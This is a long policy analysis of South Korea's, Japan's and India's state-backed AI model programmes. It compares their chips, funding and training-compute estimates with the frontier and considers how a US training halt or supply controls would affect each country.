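LG reports better results from its own tests. In November it released K-EXAONE 2.5, a version of its August model with eight more weeks of training, and said that its average over 24 measures had risen by more than 70 per cent. According to Sports Chosun's *Koo Kwang-mo stresses focus and prioritization* (2026), the new model scored 74.6 on a test of automating office tasks, up from 16.9 for the previous version and almost level with the 74.9 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek's light version. ITHome does not specify which K-EXAONE scored 8. If it was version 2.5, LG's claim to have caught up with DeepSeek looks very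 doubtful. LG promises a model with "frontier-level performance" by January 2027.

None of the teams has published its training compute, but the publicly provided chips allow a rough estimate. Each team had about 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). A B200 reaches about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 1,000 of them would perform about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, or 3 per cent of the estimate for Grok 4. Companies may have added their own chips, but probably not enough to close the gap.

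### The separate frontier project

The vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, said in October that handing out 1,000 GPUs at a time would not produce a frontier model. The companies in the competition had told the ministry the same. The government therefore plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), ten times the competition's whole budget, in a frontier project starting in March 2027. The government would take shares in the companies it selects, or in a new company they form together, and private investors would have to match the public money. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and the remaining 800 billion won would buy training data.

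That is about $290,000 per chip, nearly five times what Mistral paid for each GB300. The sum presumably covers buildings, networks and several years of running costs as well. What the chips could do depends on the precision of the numbers. A Rubin chip reaches about 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about 17.5 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of peak speed:

| Training run | 10,000 Rubin chips, 16-bit | 10,000 Rubin chips, 8-bit |
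|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (estimate for Grok 4) | 12 months | 3 months |
| 2 × 10^27 FLOP (extrapolated for mid-2026) | 4 years | 11 months |

The project could therefore create a frontier-capable developer if its engineers master 8-bit training and the chips are not divided among several companies. The matching private money might also buy more chips. Ryu, however, called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the American companies and set the goal at roughly the level of the best Chinese open models, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*.

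The original competition will continue, with more emphasis on models for particular industries, and its two winners may choose to join the frontier project. Some experts doubt that Korea needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal more clearly, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). A US halt would remove much of that difficulty by slowing the frontier's advance.

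### Chips on order and chips in place

In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply South Korea with roughly 260,000 chips from its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300. Particle News reports that 60,000 would go to Naver and 50,000 each to the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai. If all the chips ran at the GB300's speed, they would equal about 650,000 H100s, more than a third of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025.

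Deliveries appear to be far behind that figure. The only published number, from the training company AI CERTs, is 13,000 of the government's 50,000 chips. These seem to be the 13,000 GPUs, operated by Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, that the government decided to buy for 1.46 trillion won in July 2025, three months before the Nvidia agreement (OECD, *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative*, 2026). If so, they are weak evidence of how many chips have been delivered under the agreement.

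Hyundai had barely started buying chips in November 2026, when a state-backed fund approved 2.2 trillion won of financing for its first 20,000 or so, according to Faisal (2026), in *South Korea Approves $1.65 Billion for Hyundai to Buy 20,000 GPUs*. Hyundai wants them for self-driving cars and robots, and Samsung and SK also need chips for their factories and products. The 260,000 chips would be spread among five buyers, most of whom are not trying to build a frontier model.

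The public research computer, Hangang in Daejeon, is smaller. It has 8,496 GPUs, including Nvidia chips about as fast as the H100, and opens fully on 16 December, according to The Korea Times' *Korea unveils $276 mil. 'Hangang' supercomputer* (2026). At half of its peak speed, it would need nearly four years to do the computation estimated for Grok 4's training run, and it also has to serve weather forecasters and other scientists.

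A South Korean public-private alliance intends to build 8.4 gigawatts of AI data centres by about 2029 and another 10 gigawatts by 2035, according to SentiSense's *South Korea Forms Public-Private Alliance for AI Data Centers*. Of the first 8.4 gigawatts, SK would build 5, the energy and construction group GS 2.4, and Naver 1. Europe 2031 had counted only two large Korean projects, totalling 4 gigawatts. GS began work at the port of Donghae on 28 November, and the first stage of that project is due in 2029.

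American companies also plan to build data centres in South Korea. Amazon intends to invest $9 billion by 2031, and OpenAI has plans with Samsung and SK Hynix. As in the Emirates, local model developers would have no right to that compute.

### Naver outside the competition

Naver may have lost little by its disqualification. It had trained large language models before ChatGPT, and it has the largest share of the Nvidia agreement. NVIDIA's *Seoul Purpose* reports that Naver is expanding its Sejong data centre to 55 megawatts and eventually wants to reach gigawatt scale. At Mistral's ratio of chips to power, 55 megawatts would support about 17,000 GB300-class chips. If Naver filled the site with them and used them all to train one model, it could complete a run of Grok 4's estimated size in about 11 months, but it would have to take that capacity from its cloud customers and search engine.

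Naver could also return to the government's programme. Ryu wants the frontier project to be open to companies outside the competition, and the government has not announced whether the from-scratch standard will apply. Naver has the largest chip order of any Korean developer, so excluding it would fit poorly with the goal of concentrating resources.

### Could a Korean chip train a frontier model?

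South Korea is unusually strong in hardware. Its memory chips give Seoul bargaining power, Samsung also manufactures advanced processors, and several start-ups design AI chips. The best known of these start-ups is probably FuriosaAI. LG adopted its RNGD chip in 2025 after finding it 2.25 times as energy-efficient as the GPUs LG was using. Oninvest reports that LG approved the chip to train its EXAONE models, but this is probably a mistake, because FuriosaAI designed RNGD for inference.

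Inference is much easier than training to spread over modest chips, because a small group of chips can answer one user's question while other groups answer other users. In training, every chip works on the same model. Each chip must store intermediate results to calculate corrections to the weights, and all the chips must exchange those corrections after every step. This requires a lot of memory, very fast links between thousands of chips, and software that keeps the system running when parts fail.

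RNGD has 48 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100, and reaches about 256 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, roughly a quarter of the H100's speed. Matching the estimated computation of Grok 4's training run in a year would take about 124,000 RNGDs or 32,000 H100s, with either chip running at half its peak speed. The RNGD figure assumes that the cards could work together as efficiently as Nvidia's chips, which is very unlikely because they connect through ordinary server slots.

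The government is not trying to fill this gap. Its 800-billion-won chip programme will develop eight processors by 2030 for cars, household appliances, robots and drones, with Samsung making the prototypes, according to Head Topics' *산업부, 8000억 투입한 국산 AI칩 개발 프로젝트 확정* (2026). These chips will run small models inside these products. A Korean company could in principle design a training chip for Samsung to manufacture with Korean memory, but the chip and its software would take years to develop. American export law would also apply to the chip, because Samsung's factories use American equipment.

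Korean chips could still help indirectly. Every user whom LG or Upstage serves with RNGD leaves Nvidia chips free for training.

### Korean teams under each kind of halt

If the United States halted frontier training only on its own soil, Korean developers would keep their suppliers but face new competition at home. OpenAI and Amazon would have reason to move training to Korea, where SK, GS and Naver are planning gigawatts of capacity. These companies might earn more by renting that capacity to Americans than by building their own models. Samsung leads none of the Korean teams and has already put some of its AI money into Mistral.

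A company-wide halt would suit Korea best, because American laboratories could not train there either. The frontier project could still receive its Rubin chips in 2027, hire Korean researchers returning from American companies, and attempt a run of Grok 4's size in 2028. The government would have to be careful about who funds the project, because a large American shareholder might bring it under the halt. Ryu said in October that the government had not yet seriously considered whether to allow foreign investment.

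The project also has enough money for such an attempt. The state-backed growth fund, which financed Hyundai's chips, plans to put more than 10 trillion won ($7.55 billion) into AI in 2027 alone, according to UA.News' *South Korean fund to invest $7.55 billion in AI sectors*.

With supply controls, the Rubin chips might never arrive, and Korea would be left with the chips it had already installed. If the government's 13,000 GPUs match the B200 and could all be put in one place, they would need about 16 months for a training run of Grok 4's estimated size at 40 per cent of peak speed. Two years after the halt, on the assumptions used earlier for Europe's Jupiter, the same chips could match the frontier with about seven months of training. But the chips now belong to three clouds, the links between those clouds are too slow for a single run, and Korean companies and universities depend on the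 chips.

Starting from a Chinese open model would be much cheaper than training from scratch, because a Korean team could continue training it without repeating the first stage. One such model, GLM-5.3, had four times K-EXAONE's December score when Artificial Analysis tested it on an earlier release of version 5 of its benchmark. The from-scratch standard rules out this approach for the national models. In a halt with supply controls, Seoul would have to choose between keeping that standard and gaining perhaps a year or more of progress.

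## Japan's companies and state-funded models

Japan, like South Korea, began by giving public computing support to many small teams. In June 2026 its economy ministry chose a single company, Noetra, to receive up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years, according to Chen (2026) in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*. Noetra is owned by 44 Japanese firms and aims to build models that control robots. Its large cluster will not run until June 2028, and no Japanese developer is near the frontier today. The Tokyo investment company SoftBank Group has put almost $65 billion into OpenAI, about ten times Noetra's original budget.

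### Who trains models in Japan

Two companies use the SoftBank name. SoftBank Group, which Masayoshi Son runs, holds the OpenAI shares. SoftBank Corp., a mobile operator in the same group, builds Japanese models called Sarashina.

Preferred Networks, a Tokyo start-up that also designs AI chips, makes the PLaMo models. NTT, the former telephone monopoly, aims for models that are cheap to run, and its tsuzumi 2 fits on a single GPU. LLM-jp, a public project at the National Institute of Informatics, publishes its models, code and training data. All three train their models from scratch. Sakana AI, which two former Google researchers and a former diplomat founded in Tokyo in 2023, has mostly adapted and combined other developers' models.

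| Developer | Model | Date | Parameters | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank Corp. | Sarashina | 2025 | About 460 billion | From scratch |
| LLM-jp | LLM-jp-3 172B | December 2024 | 172 billion | From scratch |
| Preferred Networks | PLaMo-100B | 2024 | 100 billion | From scratch |
| NTT | tsuzumi 2 | October 2025 | 30 billion | From scratch |
| Sakana AI | Namazu | 2026 | About 1 trillion | Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model |

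LLM-jp trained its model on about 2.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the run took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1/200 of the estimate for Grok 4. PLaMo-100B, trained on about 2 trillion tokens, took roughly half as much compute as LLM-jp's model.

Japanese developers mostly report scores on Japanese-language tests, which makes their models hard to compare with foreign ones. Two years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, LLM-jp's team reported that its own model beat GPT-3.5 on such tests. Any Japanese models trained from scratch that appeared on Artificial Analysis' October index must have been at least 20 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, as the Emirati ones were.

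Large Japanese companies increasingly rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*.

### From compute subsidies to a national company

The economy ministry has subsidised model builders since 2024 through its GENIAC programme, which pays for much of their computing. Preferred Networks, Sakana AI and LLM-jp were among the first recipients. But many recipients used the support to adapt foreign models. Of ten companies that started from an existing model, four chose a Chinese one, according to HeadTopics' *経産省、国産AI開発へ5年で1兆円超支援へ 海外依存脱却狙う*.

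Officials feared that foreign developers would absorb the know-how of Japanese factories. That is a real risk when a factory sends its data to a model on another company's server. The risk is much smaller with downloaded weights, which run on the company's own machines and need not send anything back. The stronger concern, which also applies to South Korea, is that Chinese developers could stop publishing their weights.

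The push for a national company came partly from SoftBank's contact with OpenAI. Junichi Miyakawa, the head of SoftBank Corp., saw OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024 and concluded that Japanese developers were competing at a lower level. A few days later he raised the matter at a ministry council, and that discussion led to the plan to pool Japan's efforts.

SoftBank and eight other companies set up what became Noetra in the spring of 2026, aiming to build a model of about 1 trillion parameters by the end of the decade. Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, left SoftBank to run the company and calls it a "last chance" for Japan, as Stan (2026) reports in *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*. The ministry selected Noetra on 30 June and granted it 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) for the first year, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic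 AI development project* (2026). Further funding depends on progress, and theCUBE Research, an American analyst firm, reports that the government has fixed only the first two years of funding and will review the project annually after that.

In November Nikkei Asia reported that rising memory prices and a weak yen could raise the project's cost to 1.8 trillion yen by fiscal 2030. The state pays for the chips and the research, so taxpayers would bear nearly all of the increase. The 44 companies have together put in only about 1 billion yen, according to Báo Mới's *Lý do khiến chi phí dự án AI quốc gia*. That is about 0.25 per cent of the state's first-year grant, so they have little to lose if the project fails.

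*Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, identifies those 44 owners as the main risk. Noetra needs their factory data, which each company regards as confidential, and each will want a model suited to its own products. IDC warns that the resulting model could be "optimal for no one". IDC is more confident about the technical side, because Tamba led the work on Sarashina and the head of Preferred Networks directs Noetra's joint research. They are probably the best people in Japan for the job, but neither has yet led a training run anywhere near the frontier. NTT is not on Noetra's list of major participants, so the national company has not united all the national developers.

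Noetra's stated purpose is robotics, but it plans to start with a general reasoning model for language and AI agents. It aims to follow this with a model that also handles images, sound and video by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical surroundings by fiscal 2030. If a US halt made a general-purpose model more urgent, Noetra could put more effort into the first model without starting over.

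### Chips in service and on order

Noetra is starting on computers that Japanese providers already run. It plans to build its own cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, with construction to begin in April 2027. The table compares this cluster with Japan's best-known existing machines, assuming each runs 16-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed with no other users.

| Cluster | Chips | Status | H100-equivalents | Time for a run of Grok 4's estimated size |
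|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank Corp. | More than 10,000 Nvidia chips of three generations | In service by July 2025 | About 13,800 | 2.3 years |
| ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 Nvidia H200 | Open since January 2025 | About 6,300 | 5.1 years |
| Two RIKEN machines | 2,140 Nvidia Blackwell | Announced for 2026 | About 5,400 | 5.9 years |
| Noetra | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin | Planned for June 2028 | About 111,000 | 3.5 months |

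The ABCI figures come from Prabhakar and colleagues. ABCI belongs to AIST, a public research institute that is working with Noetra on the models. RIKEN, another public institute, also runs Fugaku, once the world's fastest supercomputer. Fugaku has no GPUs, and the language model that researchers trained on it in 2024 had only 13 billion parameters.

The chips in the first three rows add up to about 25,500 H100-equivalents, fewer than the 32,000 needed to repeat Grok 4's estimated run in a year, and they are at separate sites with different owners. SoftBank has probably added chips since the middle of 2025. It is also turning a former Sharp factory in Sakai, near Osaka, into a data centre, and it planned about 150 megawatts for the centre when it bought the site. At Mistral's ratio of chips to power, Sakai could hold about 47,000 GB300 chips, which would have as much computing power as Noetra's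 whole cluster.

IDC reports that Noetra's cluster will have at least 30 times the theoretical performance of ABCI 3.0. That holds for 8-bit arithmetic, which Rubin chips do especially fast, but the ratio is about 18 for 16-bit arithmetic.

Kazuo Hiyane of the Mitsubishi Research Institute considers 27,500 chips far too few for a trillion-parameter model of the physical world, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Mistral trained a trillion-parameter model on 3,800 older chips, so the parameter count is not the problem. Hiyane's stronger argument is that the first stage of training is only part of the work. Noetra must also process video, label it with language models, generate artificial data, run simulations, and set chips aside for Japanese developers who want to adapt its models. If the budget stays at 1 trillion yen while prices rise, it will have to buy fewer chips.

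The cluster would still be big enough for a serious attempt to match a frontier that had stopped advancing. A training run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would take it about 14 months. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a run started two years after a halt could get the same result in about a month and a half. Japanese buyers currently need no American licence for chips, and a company-wide halt would not cover Noetra, which has no American owner among its listed participants. But supply controls imposed before mid-2028 could stop most of the chips from arriving. Japanese companies, including the Noetra investor Tokyo Electron, make much of the material and equipment that chip factories use, but none of them makes a substitute for Rubin.

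### Sakana AI's recipe for combining models

Sakana AI's founders thought a Japanese start-up should not try to outspend American developers. Its chief executive, David Ha, put the chance of success with a gigantic model as "quite low, especially in Japan", where power for data centres is scarce, according to AFP's *Top Japan start-up Sakana AI touts nature-inspired tech* (2025). The company has developed two ways of getting better results from models that others have already trained.

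The first, evolutionary merging, combines two or more open models that share an architecture by mixing their corresponding weights in some proportion. The result can have skills from each model. Good proportions are hard to find, so Sakana uses an evolutionary algorithm that creates many mixtures, tests each one, keeps the best and mixes those again. The search takes far less computing than training because most of the work is running tests.

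Sakana AI's best-documented result is CycleQD, a method for combining specialized models. The researchers began with versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, each trained further for one skill: programming, operating a computer or querying a database. In each round, the algorithm tried to improve one skill while keeping models with a range of abilities in the other two. The skill changed from round to round, and at the end the researchers merged the best models into one. NEDO, the state agency that funded the work, reports that the merged model performed about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo at about a tenth of the cost.

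This is a good result for a small model, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was already well behind the leading models when Sakana matched it. The comparison also covers only a few kinds of task, and the saving presumably excludes what Meta spent on training Llama.

Sakana's second method uses other models without changing their weights. *Sakana Fugu* (2026) presents a language model trained to decide whether to answer a request itself or divide it among other companies' models, check their work and combine the answers. The company reports that the stronger version, Fugu Ultra, performs about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, neither of which it could call. It also reports that Fugu beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in several applications, including automated research and mechanical design. Sakana ran Fugu's tests itself and took the rival models' scores from their developers, so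 the conditions may have differed.

Sakana launched Fugu shortly after the June order against Anthropic and advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Fugu can send work to another supplier if one disappears, but the claim would not hold if the US government closed all American models to foreigners at once. Fugu could then call only models from elsewhere, chiefly Chinese open ones, and any models Sakana had trained itself.

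If stronger foreign models stopped appearing but the old ones stayed on sale, Fugu would probably do well for a time. It could keep finding better ways to combine the last American models, and might outperform each of them, while their developers could no longer train successors. Merging would also still work on published open-weight models. Neither method can reliably add knowledge or skills that all the component models lack, so the gains would presumably shrink after the best combinations had been found. Sakana AI itself says Fugu improves when the models around it improve.

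On 26 October 2026 Sakana AI announced Sawara, a family of language models that it will train from scratch (Sakana AI, 2026). It planned to start training a small version in December and publish the weights in spring 2027, and it wants a larger one with at least several hundred billion parameters, according to HeadTopics' *Sakana AIが独自大規模言語モデル開発へ「Sawara」事前学習開始*. Ha told CNBC that Sakana avoided training large models in 2023 because he considers them among the fastest-depreciating assets in history. He thinks that training from scratch has now become affordable, as More reports in *Nvidia-backed Sakana AI CEO warns foundation models losing value*.

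Sakana argues that the leading developers use most of their computing for experiments, so better research can make up for fewer chips. The argument has some merit, but a company with few chips can also run few experiments. Sakana has raised about 52 billion yen (about $320 million), according to the investment research firm Sacra. At the price in Mistral's March loan, that would buy about 5,400 GB300 chips. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would need almost three years to complete a training run of Grok 4's estimated size.

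Until Sawara is ready, Sakana AI depends heavily on other developers. Its present Japanese model, Namazu, is a version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 that Sakana trained further on its own data to improve its Japanese and make it less evasive and less biased on certain topics. Sakana reports that the model's score rose from 34.1 to 56.3 per cent on a test of political neutrality, which checks whether answers lean towards one country's values. Sakana wrote the test itself, and even the higher score leaves plenty of room for bias from Kimi. Namazu also beat Kimi on 800 questions that Sakana drew from a Preferred Networks test of how well models follow instructions in Japanese. Each question had between one and eight requirements.

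### Could SoftBank bring its money home?

SoftBank Group has more money in frontier AI than any other Japanese investor, but it has already spent most of it, including $65 billion on OpenAI shares. To use that money in Japan, it would have to sell the shares or borrow against them. A company-wide halt would lower their price just when Japan wanted the cash, because OpenAI could keep selling its current models but not train better ones. The US government could also use emergency powers to block the transfer of the proceeds.

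SoftBank can spend less than its size suggests. It lost 1.12 trillion yen ($7.1 billion) in the quarter to September, partly because it wrote off $3.7 billion on American data-centre projects, according to Business Standard's *SoftBank posts $7 bn loss as US data centre costs mount*. Much of the write-off was for non-refundable advance payments for power equipment. At Mistral's price per chip, $3.7 billion would have bought about 62,000 GB300s, more than four times the number Mistral's loan covers.

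SoftBank's debt is the tighter limit. Its borrowing equals 15.9 per cent of the value of its holdings, and it tries to keep that ratio below 25 per cent. If the debt stayed the same, the ratio would reach 25 per cent after the holdings lost about 36 per cent of their value. A halt could easily cause a fall of that size, because OpenAI is a large part of the holdings and chip companies such as Arm are another. SoftBank's shares have already dropped by more than half since June.

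SoftBank could redirect its unspent money. It is reviewing how it buys equipment for its American projects, and a halt would give it a reason to cancel more of them. But lenders agreed to finance American data centres with OpenAI as the expected customer, and they might not lend as much for a Japanese developer with few customers abroad.

SoftBank Corp. is more useful to Japan than the rest of its group. It has a steady income from mobile phones, and it owns chips and a large site in Japan. Noetra expects it to provide computing infrastructure, so some of the public subsidy will probably return to SoftBank as rent. If the United States halted training only on its own soil, OpenAI would compete for space at that site. SoftBank would then have to choose between a Japanese project in which it holds a small stake and an American company in which its parent has invested $65 billion.

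## India's publicly subsidised models

India spreads its public support for AI much more widely than Japan does. Under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme approved in March 2024, start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent AI chips at a subsidised price. The government has also picked 20 proposals for new models, mainly for Indian languages, speech and public services. The largest of these models released so far, from the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI, has 105 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Mistral's flagship.

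### A small budget, mostly unspent

The mission's budget is 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.14 billion) over five years, roughly half of what Japan granted Noetra for its first year. Compute gets 44 per cent, model building 19 per cent and start-up financing almost as much, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Work on safe and trustworthy AI gets 0.2 per cent.

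The government has been slow to spend this money. The electronics and IT ministry, which runs the mission, spent only 193 million rupees in the year to March 2025. It set aside 20 billion for the following year, then cut that to 8 billion. The budget for the year to March 2027 is 10 billion. Even if the ministry spends all of that, it will have used about 18 per cent of the mission's five-year budget after three years.

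### How the chip subsidy works

Cloud companies bid to supply most of the chips at an hourly price, and the government does not buy these chips itself. The lowest bid for each type of chip is the basis of the subsidised rate. Singh explains in *India's AI compute race* that users apply through an online portal, where larger requests get extra review. Successful applicants get a 40 per cent discount, which the government pays to the cloud company.

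The average lowest bid after three rounds was about 115 rupees per GPU-hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). A 40 per cent discount brings that to 69 rupees, close to the 65 rupees ($0.72) that the ministry advertises. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, says the advertised rate is about a third of the cost elsewhere, according to Forbes India's *India to add 20,000 GPUs, AI investments may cross $200 billion* (2026). An H100 costs more, around 140 rupees before the discount.

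By June 2026 the ministry had "onboarded" more than 45,000 GPUs, up from 38,000 in December 2025. The mission's head, Abhishek Singh, said earlier in the year that the number could reach 100,000 by the end of 2026, but the latest bidding round will add only 10,000. H100s made up 12,896 of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round, but the total also includes Intel's older and slower Gaudi 2.

Nearly 80 per cent of these chips go unused, according to a recent report cited by Financial Express, and a senior official admitted to Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake". By the end of July the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, equivalent to running about 1,060 chips, or 2 per cent of the stock, for a year. The approved total probably excludes the model builders, because the chips promised to Sarvam in 2025 would alone provide almost 18 million hours.

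Officials plan to keep the cloud companies profitable by letting them sell computing time worldwide at commercial rates. In the latest round, the government will also buy five years of GPU time from the winners and allocate it as applications arrive. Sales to Chinese customers, however, could require an American licence under the November rule.

If 80 per cent of its 45,000 subsidised GPUs are free, India has 36,000 idle, more than the 32,000 H100s needed for a one-year run of Grok 4's estimated size. But they belong to 15 providers at different sites, so no single run could use them all. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY told Singh that India should concentrate its subsidised GPUs on "a few deserving players". So far the government has done the opposite. Of the first 190 projects, 78 came from government bodies, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal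 Under IndiaAI Mission*.

### Choosing the model builders

The government received more than 400 proposals for models in 2025 and shortlisted 67, according to Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam AI to Build India's First Homegrown GenAI Platform in Six Months*. It chose Sarvam first, in April. By August 2026 it had selected 12 large models that handle several media, such as text and speech, and eight small language models. The selected developers keep the intellectual property, according to Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission*, so the state cannot simply hand one team's work to another. India is preparing to add more developers, unlike South Korea, which eliminates some every six months. More than 200 companies have expressed interest in the Indian mission's next phase.

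Pratyush Kumar and Vivek Raghavan founded Sarvam in 2023 after working on Indian-language AI at a research group in Madras. Vaishnaw announced that the company would build a 70-billion-parameter model within six months, able to compete with some of the best in the world. Sarvam took ten months and presented two models instead, one larger and one smaller, in February 2026. Both are mixture-of-experts models that Sarvam trained from scratch, and it has published the weights.

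| Developer | Model | Parameters, total | Parameters, active | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Sarvam 105B | 105 billion | – | 22 Indian languages and English |
| Sarvam AI | Sarvam 30B | 30 billion | 2.4 billion | 22 Indian languages and English |
| BharatGen | Param2 | 17 billion | 2.4 billion | 22 Indian languages and English |
| Socket AI | EKA-1 | 26 billion | – | More than 100, including foreign and programming languages |

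The figures for Sarvam 30B and Param2 come from *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a technical report on a small model for Tamil. The publicly funded research consortium BharatGen's previous model, PARAM-1, had 2.9 billion parameters and covered only Hindi and English. Socket AI released EKA-1, a model for mathematics, coding and reasoning, in the autumn of 2026. At the same time another start-up, ZenteiQ, released two models with 2 and 5 billion parameters, trained on Google's TPUs.

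Speech gets as much attention as text. Gnani.AI has built a speech-to-speech model under the mission. In November the government launched Chariot-1 (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). It generates text, recognises speech and speaks in English and ten Indian languages, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

The builders have published little about training compute, but EKA-1's can be estimated from its 7.5 trillion training tokens. If all 26 billion parameters were active, the usual six FLOP per parameter per token gives 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/400 of the estimate for Grok 4. Sarvam's chips limit the compute available for its models. Running for the full six months at half of peak speed, they would have performed 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 6 per cent of the Grok 4 estimate, and Sarvam must have used some of that time for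 experiments.

On general tests, these models are presumably as far behind the leaders as the Emirati and Japanese ones. Sarvam reports better results on narrower tasks. It says its vision model was over 84 per cent accurate on a test of reading documents, beating foreign models hundreds of times larger, but both the score and the comparison come from Sarvam itself.

### Is the frontier the right yardstick?

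At the February launch Raghavan said that sovereignty mattered "much more in AI than building the biggest models". Most Indians cannot read, write or type in English, so Sarvam designed its models for voice and for mixtures of languages such as Hinglish, according to Hindustan Times' *Sarvam rivals ChatGPT, Claude with AI models customised for India* (2026). A system that can question a farmer in Marathi over a bad phone line is useful even if it scores poorly on English coding tests. Sarvam says its voice agents have collected data from 17 million farmers for the agriculture ministry and its platform handles more than 2 million conversations a day, as ABP Live's *Meet Sarvam, The Indian AI Startup* reports.

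A fairer test would compare Indian and foreign models on the same tasks in Indian languages, where foreign models are improving fast. Nvidia trained its open model Nemotron 3.5 Super further on Indian text, much of which it produced by machine-translating English documents. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes about 2.8 trillion tokens of such text in 22 languages, more than a third of the amount Socket AI used to train EKA-1. Translation can supply vocabulary and grammar, but the content still comes from English documents. According to NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, gives this as a reason for building models in India, saying the country needs models specific to its culture as well as its languages.

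The government has weakened this defence by promising more. Vaishnaw said in 2025 that Indian models would compete with "the best of the best". Krishnan now talks of a "frontier model" from Sarvam, and the state is supporting the company's work on a trillion-parameter model (Aryan, 2026, *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*). In August, Sarvam planned to release that model within six months (凤凰网, 2026, *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验*). Unlike a voice agent for farmers, it can reasonably be judged against Mistral's models and the leading Chinese ones.

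Sarvam's customers already use stronger foreign models. On 16 November Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs other developers' open models, including Chinese ones, on chips in India. The service was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day through DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Critics asked why a company with state support was selling Chinese models. Kumar replied that Sarvam had obtained the chips for Token Factory privately and had used the subsidised ones to train its own model, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sarvam AI Co-founder Clarifies Use of Chinese Models Amid Controversy*. Krishnan accepted this explanation and added that running open models in India keeps data in the country. Barik, in *Why is Sarvam AI offering Chinese AI models*, considers it unresolved whether sovereignty means developing the models or only controlling the machines that run them.

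### A frontier run on Sarvam's chips

The government promised Sarvam 4,086 H100s for six months, according to Mint's *MeitY picks Sarvam AI to lead India’s sovereign LLM effort*. For a run of Grok 4's estimated size, at half of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, the training-time formula gives:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (4,086 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or almost eight years

It would take about four years with 8-bit numbers. To finish within a year, Sarvam would need roughly eight times as many chips. It may have more chips now than in 2025, but the private ones are busy serving customers.

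The trillion-parameter model would be much easier to build. If it resembled Mistral Large 4, whose first training stage took an estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP, Sarvam's 4,086 chips could do that stage in about seven weeks. Sarvam can therefore probably build a model of that size, but it would be no closer to the frontier than Mistral's unless Sarvam's data and methods were better.

Sarvam could also try to rent a bigger cluster. ServerNews' *Власти Индии закупят ещё 20 тыс. ускорителей NVIDIA для ускорения развития ИИ* reports that the Indian cloud company Yotta is building a service on more than 20,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, the same generation as Mistral's GB300s. These could complete the same run in under eight months at half of peak speed. But Yotta has campuses near Mumbai and Delhi, and a single run would need nearly all the chips to be at one of them.

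Money is the other limit. Sarvam raised $234 million in 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, and the Indian IT company HCLTech bought a 10.5 per cent stake, according to Shrivastava's *From sovereign AI to unicorn status*. At the price in Mistral's March loan, the whole sum would buy about 3,900 GB300s. All of India's AI start-ups together raised $1.3 billion in 2025, barely more than London's Ineffable Intelligence raised in its first round.

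### India's compute and who will control it

India has about 1.6 per cent of the world's AI compute and the United States has 72 per cent, according to customs-based figures reported by ABP Live. At the end of 2025, 1.6 per cent of the world total would have been about 320,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of OpenAI's stock at the time.

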